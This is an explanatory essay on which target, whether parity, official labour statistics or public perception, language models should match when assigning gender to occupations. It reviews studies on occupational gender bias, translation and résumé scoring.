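Parity treats women and men alike, needs no data and doesn't carry old discrimination forward. But a reader who read about as many male secretaries as female ones would get a false idea of who does the job, and van der Linden and colleagues warn of "diversity washing", which signals inclusiveness without reflecting real proportions. Parity also differs slightly from what a workforce without segregation would look like. If women and men were spread evenly across jobs, women's share of every job would equal their share of the whole workforce, which was 47% in the United States in 2019. The difference from parity would be larger in a country where fewer women have paid work.

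An equal share also doesn't guarantee equal portrayal. *More of the Same* (2025) found significant differences in how models described women and men, even though women outnumbered men on average in the personas and biographies it examined. Gadhia and colleagues told OLMo 3 the worker's gender and found that, after each stage of post-training, the content of its stories about men was 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than the base model's. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning and not significant after the later stages.

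People's perceptions are most useful as a target where official figures are poor. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* surveyed people about who most often does each job in their country. In India, the answers for five formal-sector jobs, including doctor and secretary, correlated at 0.89 with the official labour force survey. Most of the disagreement was in informal work, where official surveys under-count women, and the researchers found no comparable statistics for Kenya or Nigeria. But five jobs is a very small sample, and the correlation can be high even when people understate the differences between jobs. A model trained to match perceptions would also learn the public's mistakes.

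A model can also leave gender unstated, which avoids a wrong guess. This is easy in a short English answer but hard in many other languages. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that translations into Greek and French preserved gender ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average.

Neutral wording can also hide an association. Qwen2-VL, one of the models Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested on pictures, almost always left gender out of its descriptions. But when it had to guess a florist's gender, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not gender-specific, and still answered "male". The researchers add that image search and hiring tools can use a model's internal representations directly, so an association can have effects without appearing in any text.

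### Scoring models against more than one target

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored ten models against both parity and official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. These were older models that fill in a missing word. The researchers hid the gendered word in sentences about each occupation, then compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "the sister" and "the uncle".

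The normative score is the percentage of predictions that fall between 45% and 55% for either gender. The descriptive score is the percentage that put an occupation in the same group (mostly female, mostly male or balanced) as the official data. "Mostly" here means more than 55%, a much looser cut-off than the 75% in the GPT-2 study.

The normative scores, which measure parity, ranged from 0% to 18.6%, and the descriptive scores, which measure agreement with official figures, ranged from 34.1% to 48.9%. Touileb and colleagues argue for reporting both, which is sensible because no model could do well on both. A model that matched the official figures perfectly would pass the parity test only in occupations that are balanced.

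The descriptive scores are less impressive than they look. The large version of RoBERTa scored 34.6% on the UK data, but all its correct answers were for mostly female occupations. It never predicted a balanced split, so it must have classified every mostly male occupation, including roofer, as mostly female. Its score was still almost as high as the smaller BERT model's 35.3%.

Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with three targets: BLS data for 2023, human ratings published in 2003 and an even split. Each model read a sentence about a worker's duties and had to answer "male" or "female". Bas took the probabilities of the two answers and measured their distance from each target by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a predicted share p and a target q, this is:

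distance = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

All five models were closer to the BLS data than to the human ratings. GPT-4o came closest to an even split, but it was still 1.9 times as far from an even split as from the BLS data. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.2 times as far.

This doesn't mean that the models matched the workforce, because a model that exaggerates the skew can produce the same order of distances that Bas found. A model that makes every nurse a woman has a distance of 0.13 from the observed BLS share of 88%, 0.34 from the perceived share of 71% and 0.69 from parity. A model that understates the skew, making 77% of nurses women, would also be closer to the BLS share (0.05) than to parity (0.15). The ranking of targets therefore can't show whether a model over-corrects.

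The example also suggests why Bas's result differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who found that the order of jobs in stories was closer to stereotype ratings than to BLS data. Compression in people's ratings increases the distance Bas measures but doesn't change the order of the jobs.

Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024), in *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, treated distance from the BLS data as bias. They prompted four models with the sentence pattern from the GPT-2 study, adding ethnicity and religion, and compared the jobs the models gave women to national figures. They report that putting 32 examples in the prompt reduced bias by 65% on average.

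But the 65% comes from a multiple-choice test that asked for the best job for, say, a white Jewish woman, and treated "cannot determine" as the right answer, so the target was no longer the observed share in the BLS data. Some of the prompts also gave "The black woman works as a software engineer" as an example of an unbiased answer, which is closer to reversing a stereotype than to matching the workforce.

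The two measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Gorti and colleagues describe GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3, as a close match for the national data. But on the multiple-choice test, where 0 means no bias, it scored 1.07 before it saw any examples, the second-worst result of eight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 by always answering "cannot determine", so there is no gender share to compare with parity or the workforce. The scores are also hard to interpret, since the researchers describe Mixtral's 0.68 as resistance to stereotypes in one passage and adherence to them in another. The examples clearly changed the models' answers, but the 65% is not evidence that the answers moved closer to the national data.

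### Guessing one nurse's gender and getting the share right

Suppose a model has to guess the gender of real nurses and knows nothing about them except their job. If a fraction p of the nurses are women and the model guesses "she" a fraction s of the time, then:

chance of being right = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

With 88% women, three simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Share of women in the guesses | Right overall | Wrong about women | Wrong about men |
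|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 100% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| "She" 88% of the time | 88% | 79% | 12% | 88% |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Always guessing "she" is the most accurate rule, but it leaves out every man in the occupation. Guessing "she" in proportion to women's observed share reproduces that share but is 9 percentage points less accurate. Guessing "she" half the time is the least accurate, but it is the only one of these rules with the same error rate for women and men.

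When an occupation is near parity, always guessing the more common gender is the most accurate rule, but it is only slightly better than an even split. Photographers are 50.7% women, so always guessing "she" is right 50.7% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. That rule also represents every photographer as a woman, although nearly half are men.

### How the target depends on the use

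A company that wants to survey 1,000 simulated American nurses needs the observed share, which means about 880 women and 120 men. If the model always chose "she," there would be no men to survey. An even split could be useful if the company wanted enough men to analyze separately, but it would have to multiply each woman's answers by 1.76 and each man's by 0.24 to restore the real proportions. Without those weights, men would count for more than four times their real share.

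A nurse in a children's story is invented, and since women and men both do the job, either choice is realistic. The share matters only across many stories. If 1.8% of fictional car mechanics were women, as in the BLS data, a child who read 20 stories about mechanics would have a 70% chance of never reading about a female mechanic. A writer who wants children to see both possibilities has a good reason to prefer parity.

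How much this would affect children is uncertain. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they can enter it, and that role models who defy stereotypes increase motivation and confidence. They also cite a 2015 study by Kay, Matuszek and Munson on how Google Image Search results shape beliefs about who does which job. All this research predates today's chat models, so it makes it plausible that AI-written stories have an effect but doesn't show how large it would be. Van der Linden and colleagues say a surplus of women in high-status jobs could be seen as aspirational. It could also lead readers to think the real imbalance has disappeared.

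The share of women in each job may not be the most important number for a child. Kirk and colleagues thought that assigning women the same few jobs too often, as GPT-2 did, could reinforce stereotypes about which work suits women.

A translation should follow any clue to a person's gender in the original text, rather than the statistics. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues argue that when there is no clue, a single masculine or feminine translation is not biased in itself, though a pattern across many translations can be. Their GRAPE measure can be calculated with either parity or the observed share as the target. A system that translated 88% of nurses as feminine would score 0 against an observed share of 88% and 0.76 against parity.

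Neither target helps a reader who needs one correct sentence. Some commercial systems offer both the masculine and feminine forms, which works well for a single worker. But one of the study's examples has six workers entering a bar (a doctor, a nurse, a CEO, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner), and covering every combination would take 64 versions.

When a model writes about one person whose gender it doesn't know, such as a nurse the user wants to thank in a letter, it is usually best to ask or to write "they". Guessing "she" would be right 88% of the time, but every error would misgender a man. If the user wants to know how likely the nurse is to be a woman, the model can give the observed share.

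### Why preferences between job candidates are different

Some researchers also say that models "over-correct" when they favour women in assessing job applications. Gadhia and colleagues, for example, cite JobFair, a 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, as a sign that post-training can over-compensate. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), seven of ten models in JobFair were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

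Hoffstedde and colleagues ran a similar test in Japanese. They converted 60 of JobFair's résumés to a standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 women's and 12 men's names in turn. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name. That is equal to a one-point advantage in about one comparison in six, with ties in the rest.

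If two résumés differ only in the name, the fair gap between their scores is zero, whether women hold 88% of the jobs in that occupation or 3%. Labour statistics can't provide the target for this gap because it isn't a predicted share. A model could match the observed share of women among nurses in its stories and still favour women as candidates, or it could write only about female nurses and still score every candidate fairly.

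The preference for women also doesn't look like a correction toward parity, which would favour men for nursing jobs. Models favoured women about as strongly for jobs as nurses and secretaries as for jobs as doctors and finance managers.

Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no significant difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap in the four models that the researchers could test this way. An employer can remove the name because the decision doesn't require a gender. A story about a nurse usually needs to give the nurse a gender, so its writer can't avoid choosing a target that way.
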